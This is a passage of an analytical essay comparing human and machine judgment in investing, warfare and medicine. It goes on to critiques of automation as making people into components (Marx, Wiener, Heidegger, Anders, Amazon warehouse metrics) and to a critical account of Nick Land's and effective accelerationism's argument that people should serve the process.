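In finance, researchers can estimate how much money people forgo by deciding badly. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year. The average household, which turned over 75% of its portfolio annually, earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 for the average household and $19,100 for the most active. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain both the heavy trading and the poor results.

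The study included no trading program. But the market's return is roughly what an investor would get, before costs, by following a mechanical rule to buy a slice of everything and hold it, so the result can be read as another case of a formula outperforming human judgment. The rule's main merit was that following it meant leaving the money alone. A program that traded as often as the busiest households would also have incurred trading costs.

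The study also has little evidence about professionals, who might do better than people trading from home. And the rule can't work for everyone at once, because somebody has to judge what companies are worth if the market is to have sensible prices. So Barber and Odean give an investor a good reason to distrust her own urge to trade, but a much weaker one to hand her account to a program that trades for her. The usual argument for such programs relies on their speed as well as their judgment.

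### Soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin writes that he is convinced robots can eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He does not expect robots to behave perfectly, but he thinks soldiers' own conduct is a low standard to beat.

His main evidence is a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought all of them should count as insurgents. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, just 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would turn him in. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely as calm ones to behave unethically.

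Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might do better:

- It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It can carry sensors that see more than a soldier can.
- Its designers can leave out fear and anger.
- It need not force new information to fit what it already expects. Arkin thinks this human habit contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship *Vincennes* in 1988.
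- It can combine information from many sources before it fires, far faster than a person could.
- It can watch the soldiers it works with and report their violations.

*Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, a later restatement of his argument, adds that a robot has no right of self-defence, so a commander can sacrifice it to protect civilians or her own troops.

Several of these are reasons to use robots but not to let them decide. A drone pilot may be on another continent from her target and doesn't need to shoot first to save herself. Better sensors can send their pictures to a person, and an unarmed robot could report war crimes. Only the reasons about emotion, expectation and speed count against a human decision. Arkin strengthens them by arguing that distance doesn't solve the problem, since killing from far away can make people numb to what they are doing.

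Evidence that Arkin cites also suggests that human weakness sometimes saves lives. He refers to interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned these figures. Arkin takes them to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. But if so many men really did hold their fire, some of their enemies survived because of it, and a robot would not be reluctant to fire.

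A robot's calm would do little to stop it from following a bad order. Arkin's list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes revenge and frustration, but also punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. A robot that felt no anger could carry out a planned massacre efficiently, unless its makers had built it to refuse. Arkin wants to build such limits into the machine, but his list of "daunting problems" includes turning the law into a form that a computer can reason with, telling combatants from noncombatants, and establishing who is responsible for what the robot does.

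Machines recognise objects much better now than when he wrote. But while Meehl could check his formulas against what people later did, there is no agreed record of which attacks were proportionate. The Surgeon General's survey covered only soldiers, so it shows room for improvement but not whether a robot would do better.

### The law of war

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues that existing law does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets. Both men taught law at the US Naval War College, and Thurnher is the army lawyer who warned that an operator could become a rubber stamp. They were replying to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban partly on the grounds that such weapons could not comply with the law.

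Schmitt and Thurnher think this argument confuses two kinds of rule. Some rules forbid a weapon altogether, for example because it causes needless suffering or because nobody can aim it at a particular military target. Whether a person or a computer selects the target has no direct bearing on either point. Other rules govern how an army uses a weapon. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but an army could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert. Similarly, a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians might lawfully attack a column of tanks in a remote desert where there are no civilians.

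The rules about use still require human judgment, but Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people can exercise it earlier. To apply the rule of proportionality, for example, planners could decide in advance how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for each kind of target, and program the weapon not to attack if the expected deaths exceeded that number. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If even one death would be too many in the circumstances, and nobody could adjust the setting, the commander should not use the weapon. Similarly, they say the weapon should not fire if a reasonable attacker with the same information would hesitate because of doubt about the target's identity.

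The most important rule for Schmitt and Thurnher is that an attacker must choose whichever available means will do the least harm to civilians, as long as this doesn't sacrifice military advantage. An army therefore cannot lawfully use an autonomous weapon if a weapon under human control would do less harm with the same chance of success and no significant extra risk to its operator. The rule also seems to imply that a commander who insisted on a human decision could be breaking the law if the autonomous weapon would do less harm. Schmitt and Thurnher don't go quite that far, but they say that a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths by leaving commanders with only the more harmful weapon.

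Using "the loop" in its widest sense, Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that people are "never really 'out of the loop'", because somebody always programs the weapon and decides where to send it. They expect those people to answer for the result, and hold that an operator who sent a weapon into a crowded area when it could not recognise civilians would have committed a war crime. The responsibility gap is the problem of whether anyone can fairly be blamed in less obvious cases. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that an early decision can become outdated. A planner may have studied daily life in a district before setting the weapon's limits, but people change their routines, so relying on those limits becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after its last instructions.

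This is hard to fault on its main point as a reading of the law in 2013, since no treaty said that a person must approve each target. But Human Rights Watch also wanted a new treaty, and the fact that existing law permits something is a poor reason not to change it. Schmitt and Thurnher's better argument against a new treaty, about civilian lives, depends on the same unproven forecast as Arkin's. Even if the forecast came true, the planner would not have met Asaro's duty to deliberate, since someone who decides to accept one civilian death for destroying a tank has not thought about anyone in particular.

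### Doctors

In medicine, researchers have already made the kind of comparison that Arkin's argument depends on. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with a clinical AI system, Doctorina, and four general-purpose language models on 150 primary-care cases. Each received two scores from 0 to 100, one for its diagnostic work-up (the steps it would take to find out what was wrong) and one for the treatment it would start with. The last column shows how often the verdict on a case was "poor" or "very poor".

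| | Diagnostic work-up | Initial treatment | Poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini (Google) | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

The physicians came last on every measure. They did badly in about 31 of 150 cases, and Opus in about seven. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for Doctorina's lead over the physicians in treatment ran from 16.9 to 28.2 points. But the machines also differed greatly. Gemini's treatment score was less than two points above the physicians' and nearly 24 below Opus's, so a hospital that replaced its doctors' judgment with AI would gain a lot or very little depending on which system it bought.

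Further evidence comes from a Microsoft system that imitates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step. According to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that it also chose tests with lower estimated costs, and that the study took place in a controlled simulation.

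In 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors reviewed the research since January 2024 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They concluded that for the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone is "likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments (Landymore 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). He also cited a study in which most patients had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot.

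That study, from Oxford, raises a real difficulty, because somebody has to collect the facts of a case before anyone can diagnose it, and a patient often doesn't know which facts matter. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, published a reply by Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler. They point out that the people who typed to the chatbot in the Oxford study were healthy people passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that one of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a test of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients itself. Expert physicians rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out a patient's complaints, against 50% for human doctors, and 68% of the time for taking a medication history, against 45%.

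But the patients in the AMIE test were actors, so it has a weakness similar to Oxford's. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's other example is stronger evidence that machines can outperform physicians outside tidy written cases. In Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits, an AI questioned patients by online chat and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians who saw the same patients, even though the physicians could consult the AI's. The study measured the quality of the recommendations, but not whether patients followed them or recovered.

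Robert Wachter, a physician, accepts that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis when it has the relevant facts, and he expects it to learn to gather them. He objects that doctors do other things for patients that diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose managers may think his job is to open the door, replace him with a motor, and find out only later what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. If that is right, whatever else a doctor provides has to be worth the extra mistakes. The doctor might also stay to reassure patients and explain things to them while the machine chooses the treatment, much as Meehl wanted to keep the clinician for everything but the last step.

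### Accuracy and authority

Meehl, Arkin and Emanuel all describe human decision-makers as a source of error. This is a claim about how well people do a particular job, and it doesn't imply that people exist to serve the machine. Arkin wants robots to decide so that fewer civilians die, and Emanuel wants AI to decide so that fewer patients die. In both cases the machine serves people, as a blood test does when a patient trusts it more than her doctor's guess.

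Better average results also don't settle who may decide. A stranger who invests more wisely than you has no right to move your money, though you could hire her. Likewise, an investor can buy a fund that follows a mechanical rule, and a patient could choose a machine's advice knowing its record. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has published a framework in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care. A rule to that effect would also bind patients who would rather have the machine. The association represents people whose work is at stake, and a venture capitalist may have money at stake on the other side, so neither is an ideal judge of what patients should be free to choose.

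A convict can't choose how a court sentences him, and nobody asks the people in a weapon's target area whether they would prefer a robot. Someone else has to decide that a machine may judge them. A lower error rate is a good reason to give them for using the machine, and many might accept it, since they would suffer from the errors. But *Robots and Respect* makes a moral case for banning autonomous weapons that does not depend on the weapons performing badly, so evidence that they perform well would not answer it.

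## The criticism that automation turns people into parts of a larger process

When Emanuel calls doctors a source of error, he is judging them by an aim their patients share, which is recovery. Critics of automation think that in many workplaces and armies, the people inside the system did not choose its aim, and the aim would stay the same if they were all replaced. In their view, a slow worker is an error only relative to somebody else's aim. This complaint is much older than computers, and the writers best known for it disagree about a good deal, including whether anybody is in charge.

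### Four premises

These writers rarely set the component thesis out as a formal argument, but it needs something like the following premises:

1. The process pursues an aim of its own, which the people inside it did not choose and may not share.
2. Those people count only for what they add to that aim.
3. Human traits that get in the way, such as tiredness or hesitation, count as defects to correct, or to remove along with the person.
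4. Treating people like this wrongs them.

The first three premises are factual, and we could at least imagine checking them at a particular trading firm. The firm's program keeps selecting whatever earns more, so the system has an aim in the weak sense that any optimising process has one. Whether that amounts to a will is a further question. To check the second premise, we would look at cases where profit conflicts with a trader's own good. For example, we could look at whether the firm lets a trader go home during a volatile week when her father is dying, even if no law or fear of bad publicity obliges it to. For the third, we would look at what the firm measures about its traders and how it uses the results.

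The fourth premise is moral, and nothing we could observe at the firm would establish it. Accelerationists, who think people should serve the process, can accept the first three premises and reject this one.

A lot depends on the word "only" in the second premise. Every employer values people partly for what they add, and nobody thinks an orchestra wrongs its violinists by caring how they play. Including "only" makes the premise more disturbing but also harder to prove, because a firm that gives generous sick leave just because rested traders earn more will behave like a firm that cares about its traders for as long as the leave is profitable.

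The premises also have to all be true in the same case. A surgeon's tremor is a defect, and a hospital that gives her a robotic arm to steady it satisfies part of the third premise. But the patient and the surgeon both want the operation to succeed, so the first premise is false and nobody has a complaint.

### An aim from outside

The classic source for the first premise is the chapter on co-operation in Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867). Marx begins with the advantages of working together. For example, a dozen masons passing stones hand to hand up a ladder move them faster than a dozen who each climb with their own load. But wage workers can't arrange this themselves, because they meet only when one employer hires them all at once. The employer is therefore the one who brings them together, and they see their co-operation as his plan and his authority.

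The older English translation describes this authority as "the powerful will of another, who subjects their activity to his aims". Ben Fowkes's 1970s translation, as quoted in the study guide *Outline of Marx's Discussion*, has "the powerful will of a being outside them", which sounds more like a superhuman will. Marx's German is plainer than either. He writes of the power of an alien will (*eines fremden Willens*), where "alien" means that the will belongs to someone else, and he has just said that the authority is the capitalist's.

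The capitalist doesn't quite choose the aim either. For Marx, capitalist production aims to extract as much surplus value (the value workers produce beyond their wages) as possible. A man leads an industry because he owns capital, much as feudal landowners acted as generals and judges because they owned land. Elsewhere in the book, Marx argues that competition forces the same aim on every capitalist, whatever his character. The will is then a person's, but it comes with his position, so his successor would have the same one.

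Marx accepted that any large joint task needs somebody to coordinate it, as an orchestra needs a conductor. He thought a factory owner does this useful job but also has to overcome the resistance of people whose interests conflict with his. His friend Friedrich Engels separated these two jobs less carefully. In an 1873 essay against the anarchists, which *Outline of Marx's Discussion* quotes, Engels wrote that a cotton mill needs "a dominant will that settles all subordinate questions", because steam power operates regardless of anyone's autonomy. If Engels was right, the machinery itself requires workers to follow an outside will, and changing the owners would not remove that requirement.

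The study guide replies that Engels never asks why the mill was designed that way, when employers had often chosen machines for the control they gave over workers. A simpler reply is that somebody has to decide when the engine starts, but the spinners could vote on it. Engels saw this and answered that each of them would still have to obey the result. That is true, but a timetable that people have voted on and can change is not an outside aim in the sense the thesis needs. In *Marx and Coöpower*, Harcourt makes a related distinction between "coöpower", the word he coined for the strength people gain by working together in cooperatives, and Marx's broader term, which also covers co-operation under a capitalist.

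Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), held more firmly that the aims behind machines are human. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, later revised), he discusses a review of his earlier work by a French friar, Père Dubarle. Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a computer that would predict how populations behave and so let a state outmaneuver everyone else. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to control the rest, or that politicians would get the same effect without a machine, through methods just as indifferent to what people could be. He also mentions Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, where machines conquer mankind by using men as their organs, and treats this as an incisive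 figure of speech.

Wiener dismissed the first danger because machines couldn't cope with the range of human situations, which is a much less convincing reason now. His second danger doesn't depend on how capable the machines are.

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought that nobody was in charge of modern technology. He said it was driven by "the will to will", a will that has no goal beyond its own continuation and increase. A firm that wants profit only to make more profit is closer to this than one that wants profit to build hospitals. In a passage reproduced in For Work / Against Work, an online collection of texts about labour, Heidegger says that man "wills himself as the volunteer of the will to will".

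The word "volunteer" marks a difference from Marx. The workers in *Capital* face a will that opposes theirs, and they resist it more as their numbers grow. Heidegger's people have adopted the aim as their own, so they have nothing to resist. His account fits some cases better than Marx's does, such as a trader who is rich enough to retire but sees no reason to. But Heidegger gives no way to distinguish the will to will from people simply wanting things, and he offers no evidence that a sceptic would have to explain.

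These views imply different remedies. If the alien will comes with ownership, as Marx thought, workers could end it by owning the machines. If Wiener is right, the remedy is to restrain the people who use the machines. If Heidegger is right, neither remedy would help much, because the new owners and the regulators would also be willing participants.

### Counting only for what they add

Marx's fullest description of people as parts is in *The Fragment on Machines*, from notebooks that he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and did not publish. He contrasts a tool with a machine. A tool works through the worker's own skill, so the result depends on how good he is. In an automatic system, the skill is in the machinery, and the worker passes the machinery's action on to the raw material. Marx describes the system as an automaton with mechanical and intellectual organs, and the workers as "merely its conscious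 linkages". He says the science behind the machine isn't in the worker's mind and acts on him through the machine as an alien power.

In these notes, Marx writes that the worker who remains "supervises it and guards against interruptions". This describes a human on the loop, a century and a half before the US Air Force used the phrase. *Capital* has a similar passage about the worker whose new job is to watch the machine with his eyes and correct its mistakes with his hands. Marx saw this supervision as part of what had gone wrong. A man was still needed to watch the loom, but he had less control over his work than the weaver he replaced.

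Marx also supplies the second premise in the notes, where he says that a worker is superfluous except where capital requires what he does. This is a claim about how the system uses people, and Marx did not think machinery had to be used that way. He argues that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. He expected the labour that machines save to benefit workers once they were free. So a critic who blames the machines themselves can't claim Marx's support.

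Wiener goes further in separating the complaint from machinery. When an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", he writes, they are parts of a machine, and it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood. He counts bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations among such machines. His examples include a businessman who hides from his employees behind yes-men, and the head of a laboratory who gives each subordinate one problem and begrudges them any thought about what it is for.

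If Wiener is right, organizations can treat people as components without automation. Automation may make this treatment easier or more thorough, but a critic would have to show that by comparing automated offices with the offices they replaced, some of which were dreadful.

In *Overcoming Metaphysics*, Heidegger calls man "the most important raw material", partly because man also does the consuming and lets his own will be equated with the process of using things up. In a related essay, *The Word of Nietzsche*, he writes of the use of "human material" in a struggle to exploit the whole earth. These passages add little evidence for the second premise, since Heidegger describes an epoch without examining any factory or army in it.

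The second premise is probably false of organisations in general. Foremen cover for friends, and traders keep a colleague on through a bad year because they like him. The premise is more plausible for the part of a system that measures people. A program that ranks workers by output contains no other information about them unless somebody adds it. Automation itself makes a difference here, because the premise becomes closer to true of the whole organisation as it leaves more decisions to such a program.

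### Human traits as defects

In the chapter of *Capital* on machinery, Marx explains why factories turned to water and steam for power. He calls man "a very imperfect instrument" for producing uniform, continuous motion. He considers horses worse, partly because they are expensive and partly because "a horse has a head of his own", which is a drawback in a source of power.

He also describes how this standard came to apply to whole jobs. In the older workshops, each step had to suit the worker, even though the worker also had to adapt to the step. Designers of machinery started from the process. They divided it into stages without considering whether people could perform them by hand, then looked for a machine for each stage. People did the work for which no machine had been found, and engineers kept mechanizing more of it. Marx gives the example of power looms, which somebody had to watch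 in case the bobbin ran out of thread, until a device was invented that stopped the loom automatically when this happened.

Marx's chapter on co-operation treats differences between workers much like the research on noise does. He notes that mathematicians call individuals' differences from the average "errors". An employer with enough workers can ignore these differences because they cancel out. Suppose that one person's daily output typically varies by 20% from the average, and that the variations are independent. The average output of twelve people will then typically vary by only about 6% (20% divided by the square root of 12). An employer with several hundred workers can therefore plan for average labour and set a minimum that each person must reach, whereas the output of a master with two workers depends on who they are.

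The people who call a trait a defect may still be right. Tired soldiers do shoot the wrong people, and inconsistent underwriters do misprice policies. The third premise becomes a complaint only if the standard is somebody else's, or if the trait has value that the standard leaves out. Hesitation is the best example, because it slows a gunner down but may also give him time to notice that the man in his sights is bathing.

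Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had studied under Heidegger, wrote about people judging themselves by the standard of machines. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956, roughly "The Obsolescence of the Human Being"), he describes visiting a technical exhibition in California with a friend, T. In front of the most impressive machines, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought T. was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were beside such perfect machines. He called the feeling Promethean shame, and thought people were ultimately ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured.

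Anders draws a large conclusion from what one man did with his hands, and T. may have just been bored or cold. But Anders identified something that Marx's account lacks. A worker who is ashamed of being slower than the machine has accepted that slowness is a fault in him, and he will try to correct it without a foreman telling him to.

Anders's most dramatic example comes from the Korean War. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, wanted to extend the war to China. According to Anders, the American authorities took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain", which calculated that the plan was a bad one. Anders thought this humiliated humanity as well as MacArthur, because the authorities had trusted a machine over human judgment on a question of world war.

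The story is wrong about who decided. President Truman and his advisers rejected MacArthur's proposals because they feared a larger war with China and the Soviet Union, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951 after he had criticised the policy in public. That spring, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the decision for days before a Senate committee, and gave reasons of their own. American agencies had a few computers by then, and some official may have used one for a calculation about the war, but the choice was Truman's and he answered for it politically. (MacArthur did end up close to the machines. In 1952 he became chairman of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer.)

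Without the facts, the story is a thought experiment, and it doesn't clearly support Anders. If a machine's advice had led a government to avoid a world war, most of the people who would otherwise have died would presumably have accepted the insult.

### What is wrong with being a component

Of these writers, Wiener gives the most explicit argument for the moral premise. He compares a society of fixed functions to an ant colony. An ant's body leaves no room for a large nervous system, and its change from larva to adult destroys most of what it might have learned, so its structure determines its behaviour. Wiener calls the individual ant a cheap mass-produced article, worth no more than a paper plate. Human beings, by contrast, may spend 40% of their lives learning. Wiener therefore considers organising them like ants "a degradation of man's very nature" and a waste of what they could contribute.

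The arguments about waste and degradation are separate. The argument about waste is about efficiency, and it gets weaker as machines learn better. If a program can adapt to new circumstances more cheaply than a person can, an employer who ignores a worker's ability to learn may be wasting very little. The argument about degradation doesn't depend on comparing people with machines. Someone who could have learned and used their judgment, and who spends 30 years doing neither, has lost something even if nobody else has. But this argument holds only if employers owe people the chance to use their abilities, which many employers would deny.

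Heidegger offers little support for this premise. In *Overcoming Metaphysics*, the labouring animal is left to "the giddy whirl of its products", and he is troubled that it has lost touch with the truth of Being. This loss is a misfortune for humanity rather than an injury that one party does to another.

Catholic teaching is more direct. In a single sentence of *Rerum novarum* (1891), Leo XIII came close to both the second and fourth premises when he condemned employers who use people as things for making money and value them only for their physical strength. The phrase "technocratic paradigm", for the outlook that Leo XIV attacks, is more recent. In *Laudato si'* (2015), Pope Francis described this paradigm as the habit of treating everything as material to master and reshape. He drew on the theologian Romano Guardini, who thought that the final motive of technology was power rather than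 profit or human welfare. This is close to Heidegger's will to will, but Francis, unlike Heidegger, also blamed particular powerful groups and expected them to change.

A religious reader can argue that it is wrong to turn people into parts of a larger process because God made each person for a purpose of their own. Secular critics usually appeal to Kant's rule against treating anyone merely as a means.

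The obvious reply to both is that people agree to these jobs. A woman who takes dull warehouse work to pay for her daughter's education is using the job for an aim of her own. Marx accepted that a worker owns his labour until he sells it, but thought that once the work begins, he and his fellow workers have "ceased to belong to themselves". That seems too strong for someone who can easily resign. It better describes a conscript, or a worker whose only alternative is a similar job. The fourth premise is most convincing where people can't easily leave and have no say in how the system treats them.

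### In the loop and still a component

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian novelist and critic of technology companies, gave this complaint its best-known modern image, the "reverse centaur." Chess players use "centaur" for a human who plays with a computer's help, with the human as the head and the computer as the body. In Doctorow's version, the machine directs and the person serves as its body. One of his examples is a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps one to check the AI's readings at great speed. That radiologist can't check them properly and is mainly there to take the blame.

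Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, compares the human in the loop to a hamster in a wheel. The hamster runs faster and faster and seems fully engaged, but it can't steer the wheel, which isn't going anywhere.

Supporters of human control would agree that Doctorow's radiologist is in a bad position, because her control is only nominal, and they would give her more time. But more time would not resolve the complaint that Tang's comparison suggests, because a hamster that could stop and think between steps would still be in the wheel.

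Suppose a trading program proposes 40 orders a day and a trader has ten minutes to consider each. She sees all the evidence the program used and can refuse any order without penalty. The firm records how long she takes, and when her average falls to eight minutes, it sends her 50 orders a day. It also uses her refusals to train the program, and will dismiss her when the program can predict them. She makes a real decision on every order, but she has no say in how many she gets, what they are for, or how the firm uses her decisions.

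Wiener's distinction between two kinds of feedback explains the trader's position. Some feedback concerns single actions, such as whether a hand has grasped the object it reached for. Other feedback concerns a whole policy, as when an animal in a maze learns that its general plan isn't working. The trader gives feedback on actions, while the firm alone decides policy. Wiener thought that officials should take part in "a two-way stream of communication" with the people below them, chiefly because their policies would otherwise rest on factual mistakes. *The Human-in-the-Loop Fallacy*, a recent blog essay, similarly argues that "participation is not the same as authority", and that a person can take part in a process with little influence over its goals or pace.

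A person can also be out of the loop without becoming a component of the process. An investor in a fund that buys shares by a fixed rule decides none of the purchases, but she is not a component of the fund, because she chose it for her own purposes and can sell her holding.

The case for human control and the component thesis are therefore mostly about different people. Asaro wants a considered human decision before each use of force, for the sake of the person who may die. An officer who studies every target carefully can give that person what Asaro demands. Her army may meanwhile work her in twelve-hour shifts, rank her by targets processed, and replace her with a quicker officer if she hesitates too often. Nobody has wronged the target by leaving the decision to a machine, but the army may be wronging the officer. (An officer in that position will probably also start to decide worse,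 so in practice the two complaints overlap.)

The remedies can conflict. A rule that a person must approve each decision creates jobs for reviewers, who become parts of the process themselves if they have no say over the pace or purpose of the work. Letting them set the pace might make patients wait longer for a prescription. Someone who accepts both views would still have to decide how much worse a service may become in order to treat its staff better.

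### A warehouse in Baltimore

Amazon's warehouses are among the best-documented software-directed workplaces. In 2019 Colin Lecher of The Verge reported on a letter that an Amazon lawyer wrote in a labour dispute over a worker at the company's Baltimore warehouse. According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and dismissals over quality or productivity, without input from supervisors. Workers scanned the items they handled, and long gaps between scans counted as "time off task". Between August 2017 and September 2018 the warehouse dismissed roughly 300 people for low productivity, equivalent to more than one in ten of the about 2,500 full-time employees it had when Lecher wrote.

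Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, and that the company did not dismiss anyone without first offering support and coaching. If so, the supervisors were on the loop, and some may have had the time, information and authority to save a particular worker's job. But an override would not have changed the target or what the software counted as a lapse.

The first premise fits this case if the aim was the company's and the workers had no part in choosing it. The third fits closely, since a trip to a distant toilet could look the same in the data as idleness. The second describes the software's measure more accurately than it describes everyone at Amazon. It is doubtful as a claim about everyone there because a supervisor who cancelled a dismissal out of sympathy was not valuing the worker only for her rate. The moral premise is still open to the reply that the workers had agreed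 to the job and could leave it, though many would have lost their income at short notice if they had left.

People did later change the policy. In 2021 Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer period, so that one bad day would matter less. The same year, California passed a law that requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and forbids quotas that prevent them from taking meal breaks or using the toilet. The law limits what an employer may demand of everyone, without requiring a supervisor to approve each warning. A supervisor could not set such a limit by overriding individual dismissals.

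## The view that people should serve the process

Laws like California's slow a warehouse down for the sake of its workers. A few writers accept much of the component thesis but think slowing the process down is a mistake. The best known are Nick Land, a British philosopher, and the founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022. Land hardly argues that the process is good, while the effective accelerationists try to derive its goodness from physics.

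### Nick Land

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and co-founded a group there that mixed French theory with science fiction and rave music. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a New Yorker article, recalls that in 1993 he described capitalism as an invasion by an artificial intelligence from the future, which assembles itself from the resources of its enemy, mankind. D'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes his best-known line, from 1994: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

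Land's clearest statement came later, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), which starts from two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback corrects drift, as when a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature. In positive feedback, the result of a process strengthens it. Land thinks modern history is a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry, in which trade pays for machines that make more goods to trade. A trading firm that spends its profits on faster computers, and uses them to earn more, is a small loop of the same kind. As the larger loop tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself. "It grows in order to grow," he writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

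Land also thinks the loop shrinks the time in which people can decide anything. A society that starts debating whether to slow down will still be debating after what it feared has happened. If so, whole societies would fail the same test as an operator with two seconds to veto an attack.

A forest fire is also a positive feedback loop, and it stops when it runs out of trees. Steven Shaviro's *No Speed Limit*, a history of accelerationist ideas, points out that for Marx a tendency always comes with counteracting factors that can slow or reverse it. Land protects his thesis by defining capital as whatever can keep feeding the acceleration. If a government laboratory built better machines than any company, he could call the laboratory capital, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against him.

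Even if Land is right about the loop, it's unclear why anyone should help it. He calls it "inherently nihilistic", so he can't recommend it as good in any ordinary sense. Yet the *Editors' Introduction* to his collected writings describes an aim to "accelerate the obsolescence of humankind". The philosopher Vincent Lê suggests a motive in his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026). He thinks Land has always wanted to attack human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. But people can care about one another without believing that they have a special place in the universe, and capital presumably has no special place in it either.

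In October 2025 Land gave a different reason. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* quotes him as saying that "the only agency that remains is alignment", by which he meant cooperating with what is happening instead of resisting it. If machines will displace people in 2050 whatever anyone does, cooperating is as pointless as resisting. If cooperating could bring the date forward to 2045, resisting could presumably delay it to 2055, and Land would need a reason to prefer the earlier date. Spike's *Nick Land November*, a magazine column, grants that capital is largely beyond any individual's control but denies that the outcome is settled, because people created the present course.

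Some people cooperate willingly. Land visited San Francisco in early 2026 as the guest of the founder of Numerai, a hedge fund that uses AI to make its trades. According to The New Yorker, Land was particularly taken with the fund's chief data officer, who was working as hard as he could to replace himself with AI. A trader whose employer uses her refusals to train her replacement is doing similar work, but unlike the data officer, she didn't choose that aim.

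### The argument of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is mainly the work of two people who posted under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Fortune (2023) identifies Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. The name is a reply to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many of the people who worry about AI. In a post that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes, Verdon accused his rivals of building an artificial god in the human image and said his own side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

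He and Bayeslord set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). It relies on free energy, which is energy that can do work. Put in order, the argument is this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and disperses it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are good at this, and intelligence makes them better at it, so physics favours life, evolution and intelligence.
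3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to those that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. A population adapts faster when its members vary more. Markets preserve variety and central control suppresses it, so markets adapt better.
5. The universe is therefore biased towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more free energy. This bias is the "will of the universe".
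6. People should follow that will by speeding the process up.
7. Intelligence will need other bodies than ours to spread to the stars, so people should have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

### The physics

England's work builds on an equation that compares a process with the same process running backwards. For a small system surrounded by material at temperature *T*:

probability of the process / probability of its exact reverse = e^(heat released / *kT*)

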